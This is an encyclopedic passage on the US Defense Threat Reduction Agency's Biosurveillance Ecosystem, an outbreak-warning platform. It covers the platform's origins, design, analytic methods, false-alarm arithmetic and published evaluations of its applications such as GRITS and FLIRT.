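# The Defense Threat Reduction Agency's Biosurveillance Ecosystem (BSVE)

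## Why the Pentagon wanted an outbreak warning platform, 2009–2013

The Biosurveillance Ecosystem (BSVE) was a US government cloud platform that gathered news, social media posts, official health bulletins and other data and searched them for signs of disease outbreaks. The Defense Threat Reduction Agency (DTRA), the part of the Department of Defense that works against weapons of mass destruction, started it after the 2009 influenza pandemic. By 2016, according to MilitarySpot's *DTRA Scientists Develop Cloud-Based Biosurveillance Ecosystem* (2016), three bodies jointly ran the programme: DTRA's Joint Science and Technology Office for Chemical and Biological Defense, which handles research; the Pentagon's Joint Program Executive Office for Chemical and Biological Defense, which handles acquisition; and the Department of Homeland Security's National Biosurveillance Integration Center (NBIC).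 Digital Infuzion, a health software company in Gaithersburg, Maryland, built the platform. In 2018 DTRA transferred it to Homeland Security, and NBIC became its sole developer.

### What biosurveillance is for

Biosurveillance means gathering, interpreting and sharing information on threats to human, animal or plant health, to give early warning and to track events already under way. The official US definition comes from the White House's *National Strategy for Biosurveillance* (2012).

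Different purposes of biosurveillance call for different data. *Selecting Essential Information for Biosurveillance* (Generous, Margevicius and colleagues, 2014) separated four goals along the course of an outbreak, which the 2009 swine flu can illustrate. Early warning means recognising a threat before it causes an outbreak, such as noticing that a flu virus in pigs is becoming able to infect people. Early detection means finding an outbreak while it is still small, such as by picking out the first clusters of the new flu in Mexico. Situational awareness means tracking an outbreak's location, size and spread, so that officials know which countries have the virus and how many people are ill. Consequence management means judging the damage and choosing the response, such as whether to close schools and who should get the first vaccine.

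No one detected the start of that pandemic. Its date of onset and the exact origin of the virus were still unclear in June 2009, according to a Texas Tech University monograph on global disease.

DTRA tended to call both of the first two goals "early warning", but the difference between them matters for judging what the BSVE could have done. People can post about a fever only after they fall ill, so mining such posts is early detection at best. Early warning in the strict sense needs other data, such as test results from livestock or wildlife, and DTRA planned to include some of that.

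### Slow reports and fast signals

In traditional disease surveillance, a sick person waits a few days before seeing a doctor, who sends a sample to a laboratory. The laboratory identifies the pathogen, and a health department passes the result on. Each step adds certainty but takes time. The journal Domestic Preparedness attributed the slowness of traditional surveillance largely to its reliance on scientific certainty and sophisticated laboratory tests. The Defense Threat Reduction Agency complained in an August 2012 briefing, *24 Month Diagnostics and Biosurveillance Challenge*, that laboratory results took weeks to yield anything officials could act on.

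News stories and social media posts skip most of those steps, so they arrive sooner, but each one is weaker evidence. A tweet about fever may refer to flu, malaria, a hangover or a song. Generous and colleagues noted that, in general, data that become available more quickly are less likely to be credible.

Google had set an encouraging precedent. *Scenario driven data modelling* (2011) recounted how the company had used only its search logs to predict a flu outbreak nearly two weeks ahead of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the national public health agency. Flu suits this method because it returns every winter, very large numbers of people search for its symptoms, and years of CDC counts show which search terms are reliable. A new disease in a district with few internet users has none of these advantages.

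*Landscape of international event-based biosurveillance* (2010) compared several systems that already watched the news for outbreaks, some of which took a lot of human labour. Argus, which the US government sponsored, had a staff of 45 covering 40 languages and posted 120 to 170 items a day. Canada's GPHIN posted about 2,000 a day in nine languages, with nine people on duty in the daytime and six at night. The BSVE's developers hoped that software could take over much of this sifting, which the Defense Threat Reduction Agency's *Predicting The Next Epidemic* (2016) likened to finding a needle in a haystack.

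### From a pandemic to a programme

Christopher Kiley, a DTRA scientist who worked on the BSVE, traced it to two events of 2009. The first was the swine flu pandemic, which began in April. He told MilitarySpot that everyone in the global effort could have coordinated better. The second was a memorandum to the secretaries of the military departments from Andrew Weber, the Pentagon official in charge of nuclear, chemical and biological defence programmes. Weber's slides for a military audience, *Chemical and Biological Defense Program* (2010), date the memorandum to 26 October 2009 and give its title as "Including Emerging Infectious Disease into the Biodefense Mission Set". From then on, the chemical and biological defence mission covered naturally occurring diseases as well as the traditional warfare agents.

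Weber's slides also listed three reasons for a defence department to care about outbreaks. It sends forces to places where unusual diseases are endemic, many natural pathogens would make suitable weapons for an adversary, and the department must be ready to help in a pandemic, whether natural, like swine flu, or deliberate, for which his example was smallpox. This last duty extends far beyond protecting troops, and it partly explains why a defence agency set out to build a tool for civilian health officials as well.

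The task fell to the Joint Science and Technology Office, which already did similar work. It developed detectors, diagnostic tests and disease models, and its remit included "early warning informatics", meaning the collection, reporting and analysis of data, according to *U.S. Government engagement in support of global disease surveillance* (2010). A 2011 organisation chart from Barnett, an officer on the Pentagon's Joint Staff, shows the office under DTRA's director.

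On the civilian side, Congress had created NBIC in 2007 to combine information from human, animal, plant, food and environmental monitoring across the federal government. In *Biosurveillance* (2015), the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, described one of NBIC's roles as connecting separate datasets to give earlier warning. The centre struggled to carry out its legal mandate. Statutes and regulations often prevented other agencies from sharing their raw data, and few of them sent NBIC a liaison officer, according to GAO's *National Biosurveillance Integration Center Has Taken Steps to Address Challenges* (2023). NBIC could use public data such as news and social media without the agencies' permission, so a platform built around these data had an obvious appeal for the centre, though they could not replace what the agencies withheld.

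### What the analysts asked for

In November 2011 DTRA held a workshop for people who did biosurveillance for the US government. Researchers, industry representatives and the Pentagon's requirements and acquisition staff also attended. The workshop papers list four break-out groups with two sessions each (Defense Threat Reduction Agency, 2011). DTRA's team then visited the participating organisations and watched analysts through an ordinary working day. "That's how we came up with the capability needs for the BSVE," Kiley said.

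The dates in DTRA's briefing complicate that account. DTRA issued its call for proposals in January 2012, began the interviews in February and chose the winning bidders in July. The report on how analysts worked was not finished until August. The workshop could have influenced the call, but the interviews came too late to affect anything except what the winners built.

The interviews covered the military's medical intelligence centre, several Navy health units, the Department of Health and Human Services, Boston's public health authority and others. DTRA called what it found "BSV dysfunction". An analyst scanned many sources by hand, judged their importance with tools that were not connected to the data, consulted colleagues, confirmed or dismissed the signal, and wrote and sent out a report. The analyst then started again, usually without an archive of earlier work. DTRA also judged that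 the existing systems were limited to each organisation's mission, relied on clinical data, and could not give early warning as long as they monitored only people, and sometimes only soldiers.

DTRA paid MIT Lincoln Laboratory, a research centre, to study how biosurveillance analysts work. For *Biosurveillance Ecosystem (BSVE) Workflow Analysis*, Dasey, Reynolds and colleagues (2012) held structured interviews in person, drew a diagram of each organisation's work and checked it with the analysts concerned. They found two patterns common to the organisations. Some analysts are epidemiologists who watch case statistics for unusual clusters, work out the cause and decide what the community should do. Others read texts and data reports within their own area of responsibility, often between other duties, mainly to inform leaders and answer their questions. Both groups triage, analyse and report.

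The study sorted the analysts' complaints and wishes into six groups:

- Data: quick access to every relevant source, with alerts to new material, and at the right level, which could mean an expert's interpretation in place of raw numbers.
- Search: filters, ranking by relevance, and a view of what other analysts were searching for.
- Verification: marks on information that a colleague had already confirmed or discarded, and a record of where it came from.
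- Analytics: forecasting models, and suggestions about which method to use.
- Collaboration: live chat and help in finding the right person, but also the power to hide data or results from selected others.
- Archives: lessons from related past events, and baselines that improve as new data come in.

The analysts mostly wanted help finding information, deciding whether to trust it and remembering it, rather than help with prediction. A tool that met all these wishes might save hours of work without making any warning even a day earlier. Dasey and colleagues did not report how many people they interviewed or how long the analysts' tasks took, so the study shows what frustrated analysts but not how much delay those frustrations caused. DTRA wrote in its briefing that the interviews had established a baseline, but it gave no figures there for measuring the finished platform against.

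### What DTRA said it wanted

DTRA's briefing opened with the complaint that, with the Pentagon's existing systems, "we only learn about what happened after it is too late." DTRA wanted software that would correlate "fast data sources" with "slow, trusted government" ones. Analysts would share one workbench for searching, analysis and reporting, and would get forecasts of an outbreak's impact and an analysis of possible responses. DTRA also wanted a commercially viable system that private firms would keep running after government funding ended. It called the outbreak "our hurricane" and took as its model the industry built around forecasting natural disasters.

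The briefing included no targets for how many days earlier a warning should come or how many false alarms an analyst should tolerate. Later statements were just as general. Cleary, Antelman and colleagues (2014), in *COMBS*, gave the goal as significantly reducing the time needed to identify and respond to natural or malicious threats to human health.

The White House published its biosurveillance strategy in July 2012, while the programme was starting. In *DOD Has Running Start on Biosurveillance Strategy* (Pellerin, 2012), Weber said the Pentagon was already doing many of the things in the strategy, though its efforts had been "a little bit siloed". By late August, DTRA was quoting the strategy in its slides.

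DTRA also had a plan to address the unreliability of fast data. A sister programme, the 24 Month Challenge, sought cheap diagnostic devices that could identify a disease at the bedside and send the result straight to the BSVE, which would have given the platform a source that was both quick and trustworthy. Reports of fever alone would not have been enough. According to the briefing, DTRA expected only 8 to 10 per cent of feverish patients at the planned Southeast Asian sites to have dengue, so it estimated that it would need to enrol 2,450 people to get 245 dengue cases for judging a device. *NRL Team Works with DTRA to Better Predict Deadly Diseases* (McKinney, 2014) describes how the team at the US Naval Research Laboratory, one of three laboratories that tested candidates, chose paper strips that work like a home pregnancy test and a smartphone-based reader to upload the results. Field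 laboratories were to begin trials in January 2014.

### Three teams and one builder

The call for proposals went out through SSC Pacific, a Navy contracting centre, which asked companies for short white papers, according to the Defense Threat Reduction Agency's *DTRA RD-CB Biosurveillance (BSV) Ecosystem Focused Innovative Technologies (FIT) Industry Days* (2012). DTRA presented the project to industry that January in San Jose, California, and Chantilly, Virginia. Three industry-led teams later designed competing prototypes. The briefing lists their contracts under October 2012, but this was still a planned date when DTRA gave the talk at a conference in August. The conference programme, from the defence industry association NDIA (2012), also lists NBIC's director and a DTRA official on the same panel.

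Draper Laboratory, a nonprofit engineering laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, led one of the teams, which designed the Collaborative Overarching Multi-feed Biosurveillance System (COMBS). Route Fifty's *Biosurveillance bulks up* (2014) described a cloud network that would collect social media, blogs, search trends, news and health information, and track the health of people, animals and the environment as conditions changed. Analysts would choose data feeds and programs from something like an app store and arrange them to suit their work. Draper intended the system for local health authorities and ordinary citizens as well as federal analysts. In another summary of *COMBS*, the team proposed that the organisations contributing data and tools should govern the system jointly. The same summary credits COMBS with "greatly accelerating" the management of a biological event but gives no measurements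 to support the claim.

COMBS resembled the BSVE that DTRA eventually built, with cloud storage, a workbench that users could rearrange, and applications from outside developers. All the teams had answered the same call, so similar designs were to be expected, and the choice between them probably depended more on execution than on different ideas about how to detect an outbreak.

DTRA does not name the third team in its public accounts. Pacific Northwest National Laboratory seems an unlikely candidate, although it was developing a similarly named "Biosurveillance EcOsystem Workbench" in 2013. It is a Department of Energy laboratory, not an industry team, and Noonan, Henry and Corley (2013), in *Biosurveillance Mobile App Development Intern Competition (Summer 2013)*, date the award for their project to March 2013, five months after DTRA meant to sign its contracts.

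The competition had four phases. According to BioSpace's *Draper Laboratory Inc Building Biosurveillance System May Spin Out Company*, Draper was one of two teams left in the second phase and expected to turn COMBS into a for-profit company if it won. It did not win. In *Data Science, Analytics and Collaboration for a Biosurveillance Ecosystem*, Stark, Shah and colleagues (2019), all Digital Infuzion staff, wrote only that DTRA chose their firm "through competitive prototyping". Kiley gave no reason either. Without published scores or test results, outsiders cannot tell whether Digital Infuzion's prototype found outbreaks sooner than Draper's, or whether DTRA even compared how quickly they did so.

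### What it cost

Neither the total cost of the BSVE nor the values of its prototype contracts are public. The clearest evidence of its funding is in the Chemical and Biological Defense Program's *Exhibit R-2, RDT&E Budget Item Justification* (2014), the Pentagon's request to Congress for research money. It lists $1.117 million under "Biosurveillance" for fiscal year 2014 and nothing for the years on either side. That sum covers several tasks, including demonstrating the BSVE's data integration and early warning.

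That cannot be the full cost, because the same entry says part of the work completed an effort begun under a different heading, medical defence, which had $160.2 million in fiscal year 2013 for everything from vaccines to diagnostic devices. The year before, the Pentagon had put $3.154 million into a line for medical and surveillance information, according to the Chemical and Biological Defense Program's *Exhibit R-2, RDT&E Budget Item Justification* (2013). That line included a study of which biosurveillance data were worth having, and the Pentagon then moved this research under medical defence too. Congress cut $26 million from the wider technology budget for 2014, and the Pentagon listed biosurveillance informatics among the work that the cut would delay.

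## How the platform worked, 2013–2018

Digital Infuzion and DTRA first showed the BSVE to disease surveillance specialists at a conference in 2013. In January 2019, Stark and colleagues at Digital Infuzion, which built the platform, gave the fullest public account of it. They reported that it had over 170 data sources, covered more than 500 diseases, ran over 43 million calculations a day and offered over 50 analytic applications. They gave only the name and purpose of most of its methods, so outsiders can follow some steps closely but can only guess at others.

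Suppose a newspaper in a river town reports eleven people with fever and bleeding gums, and the local hospital does not know the cause.

### Taking in the story

The story would probably arrive through an RSS feed, a machine-readable list of a website's new articles. The BSVE collected such feeds from news organisations and blogs, along with social media posts. In an interview with the Pentagon's DoD News service, carried by MilitarySpot, Kiley also named as sources the World Health Organization, the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization, the World Organisation for Animal Health and ProMED, an email service on which doctors, vets and scientists share news of outbreaks. Other data covered past outbreaks, animal diseases and crops, as well as subjects unrelated to health, such as weather and travel.

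Automated workflows brought these sources together and recorded where each item came from, as analysts had requested in the 2012 interviews. Without that record, one newspaper report copied by a dozen websites can look like twelve separate reports. Stark and colleagues did not say whether the software recognised copies.

The BSVE could receive diagnostic results directly from testing devices, with the patients' identities removed. In 2015 DTRA was trying out devices in Sierra Leone, not specifically for Ebola, when a couple of them gave positive results for Ebola and sent these to the BSVE. John Hannan, a DTRA scientist, said in the same DoD News interview that this showed an ability to learn rapidly about a disease moving into the country. But Ebola had been spreading in Sierra Leone since 2014, so although the episode is good evidence that the connection worked, it doesn't show that the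 BSVE could give early warning.

### Turning text into data

Next, the software has to find the facts in the article. Natural language processing, the automatic analysis of ordinary writing, would ideally pick out the symptoms, the town and the number of patients. Kiley said that the BSVE highlighted keywords as articles came in and summarised the results in a table or on a map, so analysts did not have to read every article in full. Stark and colleagues mentioned "custom surveillance rules" for extracting concepts, without listing the concepts. The Defense Threat Reduction Agency did list concepts, including case counts, dates and locations, for GRITS, an application that EcoHealth Alliance built for the platform.

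Software can easily misread a place or a case count in a text. "Eleven" could be the number of patients, the number of deaths or the age of a child, and several towns may share a name. Developers can reduce such errors by using texts for which people have already worked out the right answers. NBIC had such a collection in Biofeeds, a system whose data NBIC analysts had checked. In *NBIC and DTRA, An Interagency Partnership to Integrate Analyst Capabilities*, Mui, Argenta and colleagues (2017) described the Biofeeds data as a "gold-standard" for improving the BSVE's machine learning and language processing. They could also have used the data to measure how often the software got a place or a case count wrong, but they published no such error rate.

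### Linking reports through an ontology

The BSVE used an ontology to connect data from different sources. An ontology is a structured vocabulary of concepts and the relations between them, in a form that software can use. Stark and colleagues called the BSVE's ontology the first of its kind for biosurveillance but gave no examples of its contents.

Los Alamos National Laboratory published the details of a closely related project. *A globally-applicable disease ontology for biosurveillance; Anthology of Biosurveillance Diseases (ABD)* (Daughton, Priedhorsky and colleagues, 2016) reports that DTRA funded the work and that Digital Infuzion supplied a starting list of synonyms for some diseases. *An extensible framework and database of infectious disease for biosurveillance* (Daughton, Priedhorsky and colleagues, 2017), which Stark co-wrote, calls the result a database and counts 280 diseases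 of people, animals and plants. The BSVE tracked more than 500. Mui and colleagues wrote that the BSVE's developers were drawing on existing ontology work, but they did not name it.

The Los Alamos database first had to match each name to the right disease. A program that searched only for the word "measles" would wrongly include German measles, which is rubella, and miss rubeola, which is measles. The database then recorded each disease's cause, its hosts, how it spreads and any animal that carries it. It arranged the organisms in a hierarchy, so that a search for diseases spread by mosquitoes also found those spread by a particular kind of mosquito. It arranged diseases the same way, with avian influenza under influenza, and influenza under respiratory diseases, one of six broad syndromes.

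Syndromes would help with the river town, since the newspaper names no disease. Fever with bleeding suggests the haemorrhagic group. From there an analyst could move to particular diseases, and then to data on the mosquitoes or livestock that carry them. However, the Los Alamos database did not link diseases to places, so analysts could not use it to set aside diseases that had never occurred in the region.

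Biologists and public health experts compiled all this by hand, and at least two of them reviewed each disease. Daughton and colleagues thought the procedure was probably not feasible for a larger collection. The 2016 description lists malaria under respiratory diseases, an error that in a working surveillance system would have added every malaria report to the count of respiratory disease. The 2017 description lists it under febrile illness.

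### Finding unusual increases

Anomaly detection compares the current level of a signal, such as the daily number of mentions of one disease in one source, with its past level. The software estimates how many mentions to expect, ideally allowing for the season and day of the week, and then checks whether today's number is too high to be ordinary variation.

Suppose a news feed mentions haemorrhagic fever twice a day on average. If mentions occur independently and at random, chance alone will produce eight or more on about one day in 900. A system that sent an alert at eight mentions would therefore raise a false alarm for this disease in this feed about once every two and a half years.

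The BSVE ran its comparisons automatically and ranked the most significant increases in a table. According to Tran and Nakada's *Use of IDATA Capabilities for Social Media Analytics*, one of its applications for this was Disease Signals, which Digital Infuzion built and which drew on Twitter, Google News, ProMED and other sources. Stark and colleagues did not publish the statistical method, the length of the past period used for comparison or the alert threshold.

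This kind of detection would be unlikely to flag the first story from the river town, because it adds only one mention to the count. The increase would stand out only after other newspapers, ProMED or the townspeople took up the story. Until then, an analyst could find it only by searching.

### How many alerts would be false

Even a low false-alarm rate could produce many false alerts because the BSVE watched so many data series at once. With 500 diseases in 170 sources, there could be up to 85,000 series. If each had a 1 in 1,000 chance of a false alarm on any day, or about one false alarm in two and a half years, 85,000 series would produce an average of 85 false alerts a day.

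The false alarm rate of 1 in 1,000 is an assumption, as DTRA, NBIC and Digital Infuzion gave no measured rate in their public accounts of the platform. The number of series may well be lower than 85,000, since a bulletin on crop diseases, for example, would not cover measles. But the platform ran 43 million calculations a day, or about 500 for each of the 85,000 series, and Stark and colleagues did not explain what these calculations were. If some of them tested separate countries or periods, there were more chances for a false alarm than multiplying the rate by the number of series allows for.

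In the example of two mentions a day, raising the alert threshold from eight mentions to eleven would cut false alerts to about one day in 120,000. If all 85,000 series were like this one, the whole system would produce fewer than one false alert a day. But an alert for a real outbreak would also require three more mentions, which could delay it by days in a place with few newspapers.

The ranked table dealt with the problem differently, by letting the analyst start at the top and stop when time ran out. Ranking shortens the reading list but does not make any given alert more likely to be true, and it helps to find outbreaks only if real ones tend to rank above false ones.

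Tran and Nakada worked at the Institute for Defense Analyses, a nonprofit research organisation that was helping DTRA evaluate how well Disease Signals found relevant tweets. In 2014 they collected tweets containing words such as "fever", "flu" and "virus", and analysed them with the institute's own text-mining software. Many were about "World Cup fever". A football tournament can increase mentions of fever far more than eleven patients in a river town could, so a table ranked by the size or statistical significance of the increase could put the tournament first.

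They also cited research from the University of Tokyo in which 42 per cent of tweets containing a disease keyword were irrelevant. This is the closest thing to a published error rate, but it applies to single tweets rather than to the BSVE's alerts, and the two rates can differ a lot. If 42 per cent of tweets are irrelevant every day, they are already part of the normal level and don't trigger alerts. False alarms happen when irrelevant talk suddenly increases, as it does during a World Cup. Tran and Nakada's published note contains no score for Disease Signals itself.

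### Forecasts and Twitter trends

Once an outbreak seemed real, an analyst could use a BSVE tool to forecast how large it might become. The tool used fuzzy logic, a method for reasoning with vague categories. In fuzzy logic, an outbreak can be "fast-spreading" to a degree of, say, 0.7, rather than only fast-spreading or not. A rule might be that if an outbreak is fast-spreading and treatment is scarce, the outbreak will become large. If treatment is scarce to a degree of 0.4, a common way to combine the two degrees is to take the lower one, which gives the conclusion a strength of 0.4.

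The tool was attractive because it could give an analyst an answer before anyone had measured how fast the disease spread. The strength it reported was not a probability, so a strength of 0.4 did not mean that 40 per cent of such outbreaks became large. According to Stark and colleagues, the tool combined current and historical data to identify the most likely outcome, even early in an outbreak. They did not publish its rules or compare its forecasts with what later happened. For the river town, with eleven cases of an unknown disease, the result would depend heavily on which past outbreaks the tool treated as similar.

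Another tool looked for health topics trending on Twitter and rated their severity. It used "novel lexicons", presumably lists of words with scores, so that "died" might count for more than "sneezing". It also used "reactive sentiment analysis". Sentiment analysis estimates the emotion in a text, but Stark and colleagues did not explain what made theirs reactive.

The number of worried posts reflects public attention, which may have little to do with how many people are sick. For instance, Tran and Nakada's software flagged the mosquito-borne disease chikungunya as a new topic on Twitter because of a report that one person in Florida had it. An analyst might well want to know about that case, but the volume of tweets would be a poor guide to how many people were infected.

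### The analyst's side

Analysts saw all this through the Analyst Workbench, which they opened in a web browser and could arrange as they liked. In the river town example, an analyst might notice haemorrhagic fever in the ranked table, open its source articles, search for similar reports nearby and plot them on a map. In 2014, Route Fifty listed tools for mapping hotspots, modelling, managing tasks and generating reports. Digital Infuzion later expanded a Collaboration Center, where users could send messages and share work with other agencies.

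The builder wanted the mathematics to run "under the hood", without any action by the user. That suits people who do surveillance between other duties, but makes it harder to judge why one increase ranks above another. Analysts could open the data behind a chart, but Stark and colleagues did not say whether the platform also showed them the expected level or the threshold.

Analysts could rate their confidence in each source, which moved its information up or down. An analyst who knew that a website exaggerated could rate it lower. The risk was that the first report of an outbreak might come from a small newspaper that an analyst in Washington had rated low or never heard of. Kiley did not say whether the ratings affected the anomaly calculations or only the order in which information appeared. In 2016 he said a service to recommend related information was in development, and by 2019 the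 Workbench was offering suggestions based on what the user was doing.

Some of the data were private, so the BSVE combined role-based access, which depends on a person's job, with attribute-based access, which can also depend on factors such as the person's employer or the sensitivity of the data. If a military clinic near the river town had records of similar patients, it could open them to a few named analysts while everyone else saw only the newspaper story. Kiley said that the platform could restrict individual datasets and applications in this way. A broader level of security applied to whole organisations, including US agencies and partners in Australia, Canada and the United Kingdom. Stark and colleagues wrote that data sharing complied with HIPAA, the US law on the privacy of health records. The access controls met the analysts' request to be able to hide data from selected others.

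### How outsiders added to it

DTRA intended other developers besides Digital Infuzion to write tools for the platform. *Biosurveillance Ecosystem Enhancement* (2017), a July notice from DTRA to companies that might maintain and improve the platform, describes the structure that made this possible. The platform was built on services, programs that provided its functions over the internet. These were arranged in layers, so that higher services hid the complexity of those beneath them. DTRA surrounded the services with what it called frameworks, packages of ready-made code that developers could use in their own programs. Outside developers got this code through the software development kit (SDK).

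For example, a developer who wanted to map reports of haemorrhagic fever could use the SDK to call a ready-made search function, rather than find out how the BSVE stored its articles and write code to retrieve them. If the platform's engineers later changed the storage, her application would keep working as long as the search function still accepted the same requests. She could offer the finished application to analysts through the BSVE's app store. Developers could also add new data sources.

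EpiViewer, a Virginia Tech program for comparing graphs of case numbers, existed both as a separate website with its own database and as a version inside the Analyst Workbench. According to *EpiViewer* (Thorve, Wilson and colleagues, 2018), the Workbench version kept all the website's functions and could also work with the BSVE's other components and data sources. An analyst could use it to plot the platform's data on the same graph as figures from her own organisation.

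## What the applications did and how well they were tested, 2014–2018

EcoHealth Alliance, a New York nonprofit that studies how new diseases emerge, built four applications for the BSVE with DTRA. In December 2016, DTRA wrote that all four were already helping analysts anticipate the next outbreak. The developers seem to have published tests of only two, GRITS and FLIRT, and neither test measured whether an analyst would have learned of an outbreak sooner.

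### How GRITS named a disease

GRITS ranked the diseases that a text, such as a news story, a blog post or a ProMED report, might be about. *Evaluation and Verification of the Global Rapid Identification of Threats System* (Huff, Breit and colleagues, 2016) described the steps. Bing Translator first translated foreign texts into English. GRITS then looked for keywords from vocabularies of symptoms, pathogens, animal hosts, modes of transmission and disease names. Separate routines picked out dates, places and case counts. GRITS counted a keyword such as "fever" only once, however often it appeared in the text.

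The keywords went to about 120 logistic regression classifiers, one for each disease. Each classifier starts from a baseline number, adds a weight for every keyword present, and turns the total, z, into a probability with the formula 1 / (1 + e^−z). In an invented example, the classifier for haemorrhagic fever has a baseline of −4 and adds 1 for "fever" and 3 for "bleeding". The newspaper story from the river town then has a total of 0, which gives a probability of 50 per cent. If the story had also included "haemorrhagic fever", with a weight of 4, the probability would have been 98 per cent.

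The real weights came from about 12,000 articles collected by HealthMap, a service that tracks outbreaks in the news. Analysts had given each article one disease label, even if it discussed several diseases.

### The 2016 evaluation

Huff and colleagues, including Kiley, tested the classifiers on about 3,500 health news articles and ProMED reports. They worked for EcoHealth Alliance, Michigan State University and DTRA, so the builder and the funder were evaluating their own tool.

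The test measured GRITS's precision and recall. With rubella, for example, precision is the share of the articles GRITS labelled as rubella that were about rubella, and recall is the share of all the rubella articles that it labelled as rubella. GRITS labelled only one article as rubella, and correctly, so its precision was 100 per cent. But the test set had 11 rubella articles, so its recall was 9 per cent.

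| Disease | Test articles | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measles | 226 | 93% | 96% |
| Influenza | 830 | 91% | 96% |
| Chikungunya | 34 | 65% | 82% |
| Haemorrhagic fever | 19 | 49% | 95% |
| *Clostridium difficile* | 34 | 89% | 24% |
| Rubella | 11 | 100% | 9% |
| All diseases | about 3,500 | 64% | 63% |

GRITS correctly labelled 18 of the 19 articles about haemorrhagic fever but gave the same label to about 19 others. An analyst watching for the disease would have had to discard about one suggestion for every correct one, which is tolerable with 37 suggestions but not with thousands.

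The evaluation also gives an overall F1 score, which combines precision and recall and is calculated as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). With 0.64 and 0.63 the result is about 0.635, but the printed score is 0.317. The 2 was probably left out, since the formula without it gives almost exactly the printed score. The scores for individual diseases use the correct formula.

The overall recall suggests that GRITS did much worse on the diseases that the table leaves out. Huff and colleagues listed separate scores for their ten best and ten worst diseases. Those 20 diseases account for about 1,900 of the test articles, and GRITS recognised about 91 per cent of those articles. If the overall recall of 63 per cent covers all 3,500 articles, GRITS recognised only about 28 per cent of the articles on the other 100 or so diseases, far below the average for the ten listed as worst. Every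 listed disease has at least 11 test articles, so the lists probably leave out the rarest diseases, and GRITS probably did very badly on those, which are also the diseases for which an analyst would most want help.

### Why this was not a test of early warning

GRITS's keywords included disease names. An article about measles nearly always contains the word "measles", so a high score for measles shows mainly that the software could find the name and give it enough weight. Huff and colleagues did not report how GRITS performed with the names removed, or whether it did better than a simple search for those names.

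A test of early warning would need articles, like the story from the river town, written before anyone had identified the disease. It would measure how often GRITS ranked the right disease near the top using only symptoms, places and animals. DTRA's claim that GRITS let analysts "visualize potential threats before they occur" would need at least the evidence from such a test.

New diseases are even harder to identify, because each classifier learned from articles that people had already labelled, and those labels could not include an unknown disease. In the first weeks of COVID-19, GRITS could at best have suggested a general category such as "respiratory illness", which it recognised in 2 of 11 test articles. Huff and colleagues listed recognising a new pathogen among the abilities that developers might add later.

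### Language models on the same task

Language models have since made this kind of reading much easier. Consoli, Coletti and colleagues (2025), in *An Epidemiological Knowledge Graph*, compared several of them on 171 outbreak reports in which experts had recorded the disease. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, named the disease with a precision of 76 per cent and a recall of 95 per cent. Three open models that voted on the answer reached 79 and 99 per cent. (The F1 score printed for the three together, 0.851, is wrong as well: the formula gives 0.880.)

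These scores are well above those of GRITS, though the two tests used different articles and scored the answers differently. The language models also needed no labelled examples of each disease, and they could give a name that was not on any list. Apart from two weaker models, all of them, from small open models to GPT-4, had a precision between 75 and 77 per cent. That suggests that some of the "errors" came from the experts' labels or the scoring rules. Current models are much stronger than any of these, but a test with that problem might not show the improvement.

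Details such as the town of an outbreak are still harder for software to extract than the name of the disease. *Evaluating AI-based Scientific Knowledge Synthesis with Epidemiological Systematic Reviews* (2026) tested how well software extracted information from scientific papers on Lassa fever and Zika. The software identified the country perfectly for both diseases, but only half of the specific locations it gave were right. It counted Lassa outbreaks well (83 per cent precision and 100 per cent recall) but Zika outbreaks badly (49 and 45 per cent). In *Constructing event graph and mining critical paths of Ebola virus disease*, a language model extracted 118 events from 20 World Health Organization reports. Two reviewers had found 132 events in the same reports, and 94 of the model's events matched theirs.

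The figures reported for some current systems are even weaker evidence of accuracy. *EpiGIS pro* reports that its disease-mapping platform, which uses Anthropic's model Claude, successfully processed 326 of 353 articles and filled in the disease for all 326, though some of those entries could be wrong.

Even perfect extraction cannot shorten the delay between an outbreak and the report about it. One bulletin that Consoli and colleagues processed, about an outbreak of Nipah virus in Kerala, India, gives the outbreak's date as 19 May 2018. The World Health Organization published the bulletin on 31 May, so software that read it immediately would still have been 12 days behind.

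### Counting mentions and looking up past outbreaks

EcoHealth's Novel Infectious Agent Monitor (NIAM) was designed to identify news articles about emerging diseases. It scanned online news for disease names, measured the time since the previous mention of each one, and compared the current frequency of mentions with past averages. Analysts could view the trend by week, month or year.

Tracking the time since a disease was last mentioned in the news is a useful addition to ordinary anomaly detection. A single story stands out immediately after three years without a mention, so the method suits the return of a rare disease. Despite its name, NIAM would have had trouble with a truly novel agent, because it could count only names already in its system.

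The Emerging Infectious Disease Repository (EIDR) was a curated collection of past cases of disease emergence. An analyst who suspected a new outbreak could look up how earlier ones had begun. DTRA published no test results for NIAM or EIDR. The natural test of EIDR would be whether analysts judged new events better with it than without it, but this is difficult to measure because so few diseases emerge.

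### Where infected travellers would go

The Flight Risk Tracker (FLIRT) estimated where travellers would carry a disease after an outbreak had been found. *FLIRT-ing with Zika* (Huff, Allen and colleagues, 2016) describes how it worked. FLIRT held the schedules of more than 800 airlines, with about 55 million flights. Its simpler mode added up the seats on direct flights from an airport to each destination. The other mode simulated up to 20,000 passengers, some of whom changed planes. If an airport had twice as many seats to Miami as to Houston, a simulated passenger was twice as likely to fly to Miami.

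The simulation assumed that infected people travelled like everyone else, that airlines filled all their routes equally well, and that passengers worldwide changed planes as often as those on US domestic journeys. These are rough assumptions. The first is especially rough for a disease that makes people too ill to fly, but many people with Zika have mild symptoms or none.

On 2 February 2016, as Zika spread through Latin America, the team used FLIRT to predict which parts of the United States would receive the most infected travellers by 1 April. They chose one large airport in each of five affected countries, including Brazil and Colombia. They predicted that Florida, Texas, New York and California would be at highest risk, and the Guardian published the prediction. The team then collected 163 US cases from news reports and found that ranking places by number of cases matched FLIRT's ranking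 better than would be expected by chance.

Publishing a prediction before the outcome is good practice, and no other BSVE application seems to have had a test like this. But the case data ended on 11 March, three weeks before the prediction period ended. The four states are also the four most populous, so a list of states by population would have been a good guess too. Huff and colleagues did not compare FLIRT with such a list, so it is hard to tell how much the flight data added.

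Other researchers used FLIRT at the start of the COVID-19 pandemic. *Passengers' destinations from China* used it to simulate where travellers from Wuhan and three other Chinese cities went in January 2020. *Impact of international travel dynamics on domestic spread of 2019-nCoV in India* also used FLIRT's passenger numbers, but noted that FLIRT treated the last airport where a traveller boarded as the origin, so someone who flew from Wuhan to Delhi through Bangkok would count as a traveller from Bangkok.

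### Comparing epidemic curves

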